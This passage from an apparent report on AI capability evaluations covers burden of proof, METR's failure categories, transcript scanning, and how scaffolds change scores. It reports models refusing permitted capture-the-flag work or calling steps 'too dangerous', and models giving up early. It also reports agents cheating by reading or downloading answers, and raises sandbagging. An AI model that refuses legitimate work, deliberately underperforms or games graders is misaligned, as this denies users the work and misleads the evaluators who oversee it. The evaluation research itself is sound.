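An argument that fits an accepted pattern creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, which Godden and Walton (2007) describe as shifting the burden of proof to the objector. Walton gives an example adapted from the argumentation theorist Erik Krabbe. Wilma says the good skating weather will last, because that is the forecast. Bruce replies, "So what?" Wilma answers that people can usually trust the forecast, and asks why not this time. Bruce must now give a reason. Similarly, if the testers have done a reasonable amount of elicitation, a critic who says only "you could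 have tried harder" still has to give a reason not to trust the low score.

The critic can meet this burden by naming a specific change and predicting a gain. For example, the critic might predict that the model will solve at least 12 of the 40 tasks if it is given a debugger and two million tokens per task. The testers can then try the change, preferably on tasks that nobody used to develop it. If the model solves 15 of 40 similar tasks, the original claim was too broad. If it still solves only two, the critic's explanation was wrong, or at least the change was not enough.

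A failed prediction strengthens the claim that the model lacks the capability, and does so more when the proposed change was more likely to help. Suppose *e* was 0.6, and the debugger and larger budget would have raised the scores of half the capable models that failed. If the score stays low, *e* falls to 0.3 and the probability that the model is capable falls from 21% to about 12%. If the change would have helped only one in ten of those models, *e* falls to 0.54 and the probability to 19%. Testers therefore gain little evidence by ruling out changes that were unlikely to help, and a critic who wants a fair test should name the most promising change first.

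Adding the step-by-step sentence raised the arithmetic scores but not the commonsense ones. This counted against the idea that the original prompt had masked an ability to answer commonsense questions, although some other change might still have raised those scores.

After several promising changes have failed, the next one is less likely to work, and at some point the expected gain no longer justifies the effort of trying it. Testers therefore do not have to give every new proposal the same weight, even though a critic could keep proposing changes forever. The section on stopping rules covers when to stop trying new changes.

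*e* stays above zero even when nobody can name a promising change. Before 2022, few testers would have suggested adding "Let's think step by step" to an arithmetic question. They could have claimed only that the model failed with the methods known at the time. An inability claim should therefore include a date, and *e* should include some allowance for methods that nobody has found yet. It should also allow for sandbagging, because a model that deliberately fails might do so after every change of prompt or tools. The critic's predictions would then keep turning out wrong even though the model had the ability.

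The remaining doubt can be a reason for caution without being a reason to believe that the model has the ability. Walton describes a pilot who told passengers to fasten their seat belts again although he had no evidence of more turbulence. An unnecessary warning would cause a small inconvenience, but failing to give a necessary one might lead to an injury. Hinton similarly argues that it is sensible to handle a gun that might be loaded as if it were, but that this does not mean one should believe it is. In the same way, a developer can restrict a model in case it has an ability that nobody has managed to elicit.

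## Reading the failed runs for fixable causes

Testers can often find out why a run failed by reading its transcript, which records the instructions, the model's written reasoning, the commands it gave and what the tools returned. The model that solved two of 40 software tasks failed 38 runs. If the command line returned nothing in ten of them, the testers have a fault to repair. If the model instead read the right code every time and misunderstood it, the low score is better evidence that it lacks the ability. Reading transcripts therefore helps testers estimate *e*, the chance that a capable model would score low in their set-up.

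### How METR sorts failures

METR's elicitation guidelines sort failures by how easily testers could fix them. The categories include spurious failures, real failures, and "tradeoffs", where a fix that helps on one task might hurt performance on others.

| Type | How to recognise it | Examples | What testers do on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix works on nearly every task | The software cuts off part of the instructions; the model refuses; the model submits an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left | Repair it |
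| Real | There is no obvious fix, and more work may not help | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept; it struggles to use what it read earlier in the run | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix for this task may cause failures on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; the browser misreads one unusual website | Repair it, or try to fix it on the development set and leave whatever remains |

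METR always counts failures caused by bugs as spurious. Failures caused by a model's bad habits are harder to classify. METR counts these as spurious if an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct the habit, GPT-4 could learn to identify it accurately, and it recurs, mostly in the same direction. One such habit is always assuming that a task should be easier than it is. If a model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens it will need, METR counts the failure as real.

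A failure caused by missing knowledge is spurious if a note included in every prompt, such as today's date or an explanation of the tools, would supply that knowledge, but real if the model needs a hint about one particular task.

The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the development set and work out why each failed run failed.
2. Fix the spurious failures, and try to fix the most important of the others by improving the scaffold or training the model.
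3. Repeat until no spurious failures remain and the testers have dealt with every major type of failure. They may also stop once they have dealt with the five largest causes, if new types keep appearing.
4. Run the test set. Repair spurious failures, along with any other type that the testers decided to repair while working on the development set.

In her interview with Filan, Barnes described this as closer to a protocol than to a benchmark, which is usually just a data set.

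METR allows three kinds of repair on the test set. Testers can fix the fault and run the task again, correct the fault and let the model continue from that point, or count the run as a success. The choice can change the score a lot. In the software example, counting the ten runs with the broken command line as successes would give 12 out of 40. Running them again with a working command line might produce only three successes, for a total of five. Since 12 is the highest score this repair could give, testers don't need to rerun the tasks if 12 is still below the danger threshold.

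An outside reviewer can check the work by reading the test-set transcripts. Each failed run needs a summary of what went wrong, and the cause must be a real failure or a tradeoff. The testers must also have a reason for leaving it, for example that it never appeared on the development set, that they tried and failed to fix it there, that their fix did not carry over to the test set, or that it remained after they had dealt with the five largest causes. A refusal left in the results would not pass this review. METR also asks for a written explanation of every imperfect run in the final report, alongside the testers' declarations about their effort (see the section on when the effort has been enough).

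When METR published the guidelines, it had not tested its categories by experiment or used the procedure for a full evaluation. It also chose the number five by judgment. METR hopes that a small, experienced team could complete the procedure within a month, but says that finding and correcting failures on the test set may take a lot of labour. Testers often have less than a month. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 and still saw many potentially fixable failures at the end, so it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do.

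### Warning signs in the scores

Some patterns in the scores suggest a problem before anyone opens a transcript. If the tasks range from easy to hard, the success rate should fall from near 100% on the easiest towards zero on the hardest. A model that often fails the easiest tasks may be poorly elicited. Very different scores on repeated runs of one task can mean that the instructions are ambiguous, that the software sometimes crashes, or that a lucky guess earns most of the points.

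METR also expects a new model to be about as good as older ones at the basics, such as following instructions and using tools in the required format. If it is noticeably worse, testers should suspect the set-up first. When the development score is far above the test score, the testers may have fitted the set-up too closely to the development tasks. METR suggests also trying a less closely fitted version, in case the fitting has lowered the test score.

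Excluding or repeating runs that failed for spurious reasons should raise a model's score or leave it unchanged. METR therefore treats a significant fall in the score as evidence that someone is gaming the test to make the model look weak.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied τ-bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent plays an airline's customer-service worker. The agent looks up bookings in a database and follows a policy document, while another model plays the customer. The researchers looked for tasks that nearly every model failed, and on which stronger models did relatively worse than weaker ones. They used these tasks to write instructions for two language models, which judged whether the agents' answers should have counted as correct. The researchers then checked each question by hand.

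Researchers found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and another eight had faults in the database or the grading. The benchmark's strictest measure is the share of tasks that a model solves in five attempts out of five. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average on this measure across 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

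However, the rise came entirely from removing tasks on which the models had averaged about 1.6%, since (40.0 + 1.6) ÷ 2 = 20.8, and the models did not solve anything new. The search also started from tasks that models failed, so it was more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. But Kirgis and colleagues learned afterwards that another team had already found many of the same faults, which makes it less likely that they were explaining away real failures.

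Grading faults have also lowered individual models' scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks from METR, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In CORE-Bench, where agents have to reproduce the results of published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of answers, which led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Reading thousands of transcripts

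In 2025, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined 6,390 of its own transcripts and reported the results in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Nine unnamed models had each made ten attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. A run ended when the model found the hidden text, filled its context window, or used 2.5 million tokens.

One model, B4, refused the task in about 30% of its runs. Those transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually sent its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Someone who saw only the pass rate would have assumed that B4 had tried the task in these runs and failed.

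Other models gave up less openly. After a first attempt, they declared the task impossible, asked the user for help, or wrote instructions for someone else to follow. In a sample of failed runs, three models made statements like these in 20% to 60% of their messages. The same three used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold was designed for a tool call in every message. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter summary, reports that two agents used tools in fewer than 50%. Each missing tool call triggered a prompt to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the model's context. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, though testers had set it to "high".

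UK AISI did not fix these problems and rerun the tests, so it could not say how much the problems had lowered the scores. It concluded that B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate, and that it could not make claims about tasks the model had not attempted.

Many of these transcripts are longer than 10,000 words, so testers have to choose what to read. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend reading a mix of passes and failures, some in full and others only at the beginning and end. They also suggest looking at runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, tasks whose scores varied widely across attempts, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

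In Dubois and colleagues' worked example, a model did worse than expected on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. In some of the low-scoring transcripts, the agent declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. To see how common this was, they searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because the models refused in many different ways.

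Testers can catch more of this variety with a scanner, usually a language model that reads transcripts and looks for a pattern they describe. UK AISI paid about £30 to scan 90 failed runs for one kind of statement, such as a request for more information. It got more reliable results when the scanner read one message at a time instead of the whole transcript.

Scanners make mistakes too. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) compared scanners with human graders on transcripts they had not used to develop the scanners. Broken tools and unclear answer formats, two of the faults they looked for, can make a score too low.

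A scanner based on GPT-5.4 caught about 74% of the broken-tool faults that the graders confirmed, but its results imply that only about one in six of its flags was correct. A scanner based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 17%. For unclear formats, each scanner alone caught less than half of the faults, and together they caught 61%. All these figures are uncertain because the graders confirmed few faults and could see the scanners' output, which may have influenced them.

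Many false alarms came from a lack of background knowledge. For example, CORE-Bench deliberately leaves agents to install the software they need, but the scanners reported missing software as a fault. Mohl and colleagues therefore recommend that people check what the scanners flag. Some flags were correct. One CORE-Bench task asked for the colour of a line in a graph and accepted "blue" but marked "light blue" wrong. Other tasks did not specify how many digits a numerical answer should have, although the grader required an exact match.

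Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many clean transcripts testers need before they can conclude that a fault is rare. Suppose a fault affects 5% of transcripts and a human reader notices it 80% of the time. Each transcript has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% chance of revealing it, so the chance of finding nothing in 75 transcripts is 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%. With a scanner that catches only half the faults, testers would need about 120 transcripts for the same confidence. Both figures assume the transcripts are independent.

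### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that reasoning models break down on puzzles beyond a certain size, and critics replied that the test was at fault. The researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could control. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

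The models had to list every move without using tools, and a program checked the list. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could use up to 64,000 tokens, was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell almost to zero. Near that point, they also began to reason for less time, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that this might be a fundamental limit of such models.

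Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply for which Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing, argued that the longer lists risked running into the token limit. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen assumed ten tokens per move:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
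| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

The 64,000-token limit therefore rules out a complete answer with 13 or more disks. With 12 disks, a model could still list the moves but would have only about 23,000 tokens left for reasoning. The limit does not explain the collapse at seven or eight disks. A list for eight disks takes about 4% of the limit, so a model could write it out ten times while reasoning, give its final answer and still have more than half its tokens left.

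An earlier version of the reply put the budget limit closer to the point where accuracy collapsed. It assumed that a model would write out the growing solution again at every step, which would have exhausted the budget at about seven disks. Commenters pointed out that the models did not do this with long solutions, and Lawsen corrected the paper. The corrected version acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well before the limit.

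Lawsen then argued that the models had chosen to stop early. In an informal replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." METR would class this as a spurious failure, because the model gave up with tokens to spare. But a model that only stops early leaves an incomplete list of correct moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves well before the end. The first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. Counting how many failed runs contained a wrong move and how many simply stopped would test Lawsen's explanation more directly.

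Small errors may explain more of the collapse. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.9933, independently of the others, would solve seven disks 43% of the time, eight disks 18% and nine disks only 3%. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in the study, solved eight disks in 18.2% of its attempts and collapsed at nine. A sharp fall in accuracy can therefore come from a constant error rate of less than 1% per move, without any sudden loss of reasoning ability.

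Shojaee and colleagues tested a related idea, that random word choice had caused the errors. They made R1 always choose the most probable next token, and it collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks. This counts against random word choice as the main cause, but a model can make mistakes at a steady rate without any randomness.

Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, was better founded. Several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds only three people, so the models had received zero on puzzles that could not be solved. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited River Crossing to five pairs and the Tower of Hanoi to 12 disks. Their main result did not change, because the models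 had mostly begun to fail River Crossing at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

Both sides also changed the task to find out what the models were failing to do. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same point. They found the same with a less familiar puzzle in which the player swaps two rows of checkers.

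These results are fairly consistent. The models could write down the method for the Tower of Hanoi, but could not follow it by hand for hundreds of moves without a mistake. Under METR's scheme, a failure at logic is a tradeoff if the model could have done the logic in code, and real if the model has to do it itself, so the right classification depends on what the model is said to be unable to do. The claim that these models cannot reliably list 255 moves without tools still held after the dispute, but the claim that they cannot solve the Tower of Hanoi fails if they are allowed to run a program.

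Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the students understand the method. That purpose is reasonable, but a test without tools supports a claim about unaided reasoning, not about what someone could do with the model. The models in the two papers also all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results do not show where a current model would fail.

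### When testers repair too much

Asking for a program instead of a list of moves may be a fair correction or a different test. Testers face the same uncertainty whenever they repair a failed run, and if they treat a real failure as spurious, the score will be too high.

Suppose exploiting a software flaw takes six steps and the model goes wrong at four of them, but the tester corrects each mistake and lets the model continue until it finishes. The run might look like a success after a few repairs, but the model did only two steps by itself. METR's conditions for spurious failures help prevent this. For example, restarting a frozen command line takes no knowledge of security and would help on any task, whereas telling the model to examine the login page takes expertise, helps only on this task, and gives away part of the answer.

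Rerunning failed tasks can raise a score even if the repair does nothing. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task, two independent attempts give it a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance of at least one success. To avoid mistaking luck for improvement, testers can rerun every task with the new set-up, including the ones the model passed, and compare the results with those of the first run.

Testers who look for faults only in failed runs also bias the score upward, because they correct undeserved failures but keep undeserved successes. Mohl and colleagues found CORE-Bench tasks in which the agent could read the answer in the code for a graph, without reproducing the research. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it has used similar tools to look for cheating.

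METR is stricter about removing successes than about repairing failures, because a developer that wanted a low score could dismiss good runs as flukes. It recommends changing and rerunning a task because of a suspect success only if the code clearly does something other than what the task description says, or if people who try the task again find it much easier than the original human testers did. Testers who suspect that the model has memorised a solution need specific evidence, such as long passages that match a published answer, and not just an unusually high score.

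## Varying prompts, tools and scaffolds

A poor set-up can cause a run to fail even when the transcript looks normal. In the 2022 arithmetic study, nothing in the plain-prompt runs showed that adding one sentence to the prompt would help. Testers can find shortfalls like this only by changing the set-up and running the tasks again.

### What to change, and in what order

It makes sense to start with easy changes to the parts of the setup that every task shares, because a fault in those parts lowers the score of every variant tested later. For example, if the scoring program rejects correct answers that end in a space, a comparison of three scaffolds may only measure how often each one adds that space. A reasonable order is instructions and worked examples, answer format, tools, memory, and finally the scaffold's structure.

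Instructions can lower a score by leaving out facts about the situation. When METR ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programming, the model ended many runs with a report to a user who did not exist, offering to do more if the user wanted. Evaluators can use the prompt to tell the model that nobody will reply, how many tokens it has left, and that it should check its answer before submitting. Worked examples of good answers can help more than an instruction, as they did in the arithmetic study.

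The answer format matters because graders often compare text exactly. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained a space or a line break. Limits on reply length can also make a good attempt fail. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran several models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs real software. With Qwen3.8-27B, 34 runs in the OpenCode scaffold ended when a reply reached its maximum length, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, prompts the model to continue when a reply reaches the limit. On the affected tasks, a higher limit raised OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, although chance could explain a gain of that size (p = 0.076).

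*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of tools by starting with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line, and adding one component at a time. On ProgramBench, where an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, separate tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files raised two models' scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points. A command line can already do all four jobs, so the tools probably helped by making those jobs easier to do correctly. Some models don't need this help. When Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5's result on 45 hard tasks changed by at most one task.

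A tool can also raise a score by letting the agent look up the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had internet access, and in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the published repair from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

A run can produce more text than the model can take in at once. The scaffold can then drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, which developers call compaction. If it does neither, the run ends. This happened in 11 of 45 runs with Qwen3.8-27B in mini-SWE-agent, though mostly on tasks that the model also failed in other scaffolds. When Hu and colleagues added memory compression, it cut the text sent to the two models by 54% and 77% but lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, perhaps because the summaries left out requirements that the agent needed later.

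The simplest scaffold is a single loop of actions and results, often called ReAct. A planner-then-executor scaffold first has the model write a plan without using tools, then gives that plan to a fresh copy of the model to carry out. At every step in METR's Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy, others propose several possible actions, and a third group rates the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

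A loop may let a model continue with a bad approach for too long, and a planner or rater might prevent this. In one ProgramBench task, an agent in the minimal scaffold ran the original program 133 times to see how it behaved, but its own version passed only 25% of the tests. With all of Hu and colleagues' components, the agent ran the original 43 times and its version passed 68%. In another task, the agent ran the original only three times in the minimal scaffold and its version passed 62%, while with all the components it ran the original 45 times and its version passed 75%. But a plan can also keep a model on a bad approach. METR saw Claude Opus 4.5 follow a four-step plan in Claude Code, discover at the last step that its solution was poor, and submit it anyway.

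*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, concludes that a scaffold's complexity does not predict how well it works. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, helper agents designed for the task raised the scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points, while general-purpose helpers lowered them. All the components together added 7.4 and 6.2 points, even though some of them lowered the scores when added alone. Testers therefore need to try promising combinations as well as single changes.

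A scaffold can also perform so much of the task that the score is a poor measure of the model's ability. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the software performs every critical step and the model only fills in a template. This gives the highest average score but hides the differences between models. It may be a fair test of a product, but anyone using it to make a claim about the model should state which decisions the scaffold made.

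### Choosing a variant on the development set

If a tester tries five variants and reports the best score, part of that score is probably luck. Liu and Han reran the same models in the same scaffolds on their 45 hard tasks, and the result changed on 13% of them, or about six. If those changes are independent, the score of a single run has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. The best of five equally good variants would then score about 4.4 points above their true average.

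Choosing the variant on a development set keeps lucky results in that comparison from inflating the test score. Testers can still choose a weaker variant because it got lucky on the development set, and the test score will then be lower than the model could have achieved. Rerunning the leading variants before choosing reduces that risk.

Liu and Han compared three scaffolds in two runs, using one DeepSeek model and about 445 tasks. In the first run, the scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant. Over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and not significant. A researcher who did only the second run would have reported that the scaffold mattered.

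The test set should not contain near-copies of development tasks, because a variant of the prompt, tools or scaffold may fit the form they share. *Harness-Bench* (2026) therefore puts all tasks with the same grading template in the same set. Testers should also choose the variant separately for each model, since the best scaffold for one can be the worst for another.

### Evidence that scaffolds matter a lot

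Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran one of the more carefully planned comparisons and published the hypotheses in advance. GAIA is a benchmark that tests general assistants on questions requiring web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2. Five models each attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds: ReAct, a planner followed by an executor, and a design in which a planner, an actor and a rater take turns.

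This table gives accuracy on Level 2 and the gap between the best and worst scaffolds at both levels. It leaves out runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner then executor | Gap, Level 2 (points) | Gap, Level 1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 13 |
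| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 4 |

The largest gap is 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on Level 2. A tester who used only ReAct would have concluded that the model fails almost half of these questions, when it could answer about five in six.

Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, although the published plan had it on. This limits how far the result extends, because a planning step may have done something that the models normally do for themselves.

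ReAct also had different tools. It gave the model a web browser to operate page by page, while the other two scaffolds provided a search tool and a text editor. The 28-point gap therefore combines the effects of structure and tools. The two scaffolds with identical tools differed by only 1.3 points for Opus, so the tools may account for much of its gap. But the same two scaffolds differed by 26 points for Haiku and 11 for Gemini, so structure mattered for some models.

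Of the 6,255 planned runs, 348 never finished, mostly because of the fault in Anthropic's interface, which affected the two planning scaffolds. Opus's gap of 28 points would shrink to 14 if all its affected runs were counted as failures, and grow to about 31 if they were all counted as successes.

Older comparisons found differences of a similar size. Starace cites a 2025 paper by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the harder SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

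Scaffolds can change the cost of a success even more than the success rate. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of 18 models' results on benchmarks including GAIA and CORE-Bench. Most models ran in both a general scaffold and one built for the benchmark. In some cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Most tests have a spending limit, so an expensive scaffold can lower a model's score. If a task costs $0.50 in one scaffold and $50 in another, a limit of $5 per task will cause the model to fail in the second scaffold only.

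Changing the scaffold also changed how models ranked. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a general scaffold with a specialised one on GAIA, any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order, where 50% would mean the rankings were unrelated. Rankings on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, mostly held. Gundlach and colleagues caution that their results depend on the one general scaffold they used, and that the specialised scaffolds may fit their own benchmarks too closely.

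### The two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, uses a plain scaffold so that models from different companies face the same conditions.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI argued that this scaffold caused some of its low scores by discarding the model's private reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest messages once the history grew long. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced dropped messages with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote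 about a sixth as many tokens.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, at six levels of reasoning effort in each. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in the standard scaffold, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in a "Provider Adapter" scaffold with OpenAI's memory features, at about $19,000. Luck in choosing the best run can't explain the gap, because the worst adapter score was 96.7%.

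The dispute is about what the higher figure measures. ARC Prize says the two scaffolds measure different things. With the standard one, the model decides what to write down and remember, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could learn any skill a person can, should be able to handle the games under those conditions. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. OpenAI had argued in July that its models train and work with their earlier reasoning available, so a test without it partly measures the effect of the settings.

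TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that an assembled system achieved the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. It adds that news reports, including TNW's own, had compared this figure with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard scaffold. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Readers could make a similar mistake with the statement by ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt on OpenAI's launch page that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark, because the supporting result, that Astra needed fewer actions than people on 96% of levels, came from the adapter.

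The higher score is better evidence about what Astra cannot do. The adapter records the model's own work and gives no hints about the games, and TNW acknowledges that any developer can use the same features. Someone who saw only the 62.7% score and concluded that Astra could not solve the remaining games would have been wrong. The lower score still supports the narrower claim that Astra does much worse when it has to rely on its own notes.

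### Evidence that scaffolds matter little

In February 2026, METR tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds were lowering models' measured time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 using its ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 using its Triframe scaffold. It then ran Opus in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models.

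METR compared the scaffolds by bootstrapping, which meant repeatedly drawing random samples from its results and counting how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favoured METR's own scaffold, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Opus's score in Claude Code was still rising somewhat near the limit of 8 million tokens, which suggested that it might need more. When METR reran the test with 32 million, the preliminary time horizon barely changed. The comparison has other limits. METR used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may suit Codex better. It also thought that telling the agents not to give up early could bring moderate gains. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while METR's agents worked alone. Finding no significant difference also does not prove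 that the scaffolds are equally good.

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated runs without changing anything to measure how much results varied by chance. On the 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the original scaffold. Switching models changed the result on 26%.

On a larger set of about 445 tasks, Liu and Han compared each pair of scaffolds on four models. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the 90% confidence interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions are about 20 times as long.

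There were exceptions in both directions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, probably in part because of the cut-off replies. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

An average over several models can hide a larger scaffold effect on one of them. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measured how often models followed banking rules in five scaffolds. Averaged over four models, scores ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across the scaffolds. But one model, qwen3.8-flash-next, got 93.6% of cases right when a reviewer checked its work and 82.1% when it could reach the rules only through a search tool. For another model, the choice of scaffold had no detectable effect.

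### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the tasks. Repairing a known fault usually means finding and changing a few lines of code, and a command line is enough for that. Long puzzle games and whole programs require an agent to remember what it has learned and decide what to investigate next, so the scaffold has more opportunities to improve or worsen the result. In Hu and colleagues' study, Claude Code was 9.5 and 7.6 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on ProgramBench, far more than the 0.2 points Liu and Han found on fault repair, though the two studies used different models.

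How much a scaffold appears to help also depends on the baseline. A good scaffold shows a larger gain over one that discards the model's reasoning than over one that already works. METR's baselines were fairly strong, because it had used them on many models. Its preliminary results also suggested that each model had run in the better of METR's two scaffolds, ReAct for Opus and Triframe for GPT-5. At the other extreme, Liu and Han cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% when barely connected to the benchmark and 73.4% when connected properly. A gap like this comes from a faulty connection, which testers should fix before comparing scaffold designs.

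Models also differ in which scaffolds suit them. On GAIA, splitting planning from execution gave Gemini its best Level 2 score and Haiku its worst. Training can cause these differences. Liu and Han cite a finding by Thangarajah and colleagues that models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could gain an advantage by training Claude inside Claude Code. Any such advantage was small in Liu and Han's tests, where Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

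Developers may also have trained a model to do what the scaffold would otherwise add (the section on fine-tuning covers METR's 2024 study of GPT-4, which is relevant here). A reasoning model already plans and checks its work, so an external planner may add little. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning in one Qwen model, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the two fuller scaffolds. This is weak evidence, from one model on 45 tasks, that a scaffold can partly replace reasoning. The large effects that Starace and Hu and their colleagues found may therefore overstate what a tester would find with reasoning on, since both teams ran their models with reasoning off.

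### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

If stronger models plan and correct their mistakes on their own, the choice of scaffold should matter less as models improve. Testers could then rely on one simple scaffold for the most capable models, whose low scores matter most for safety.

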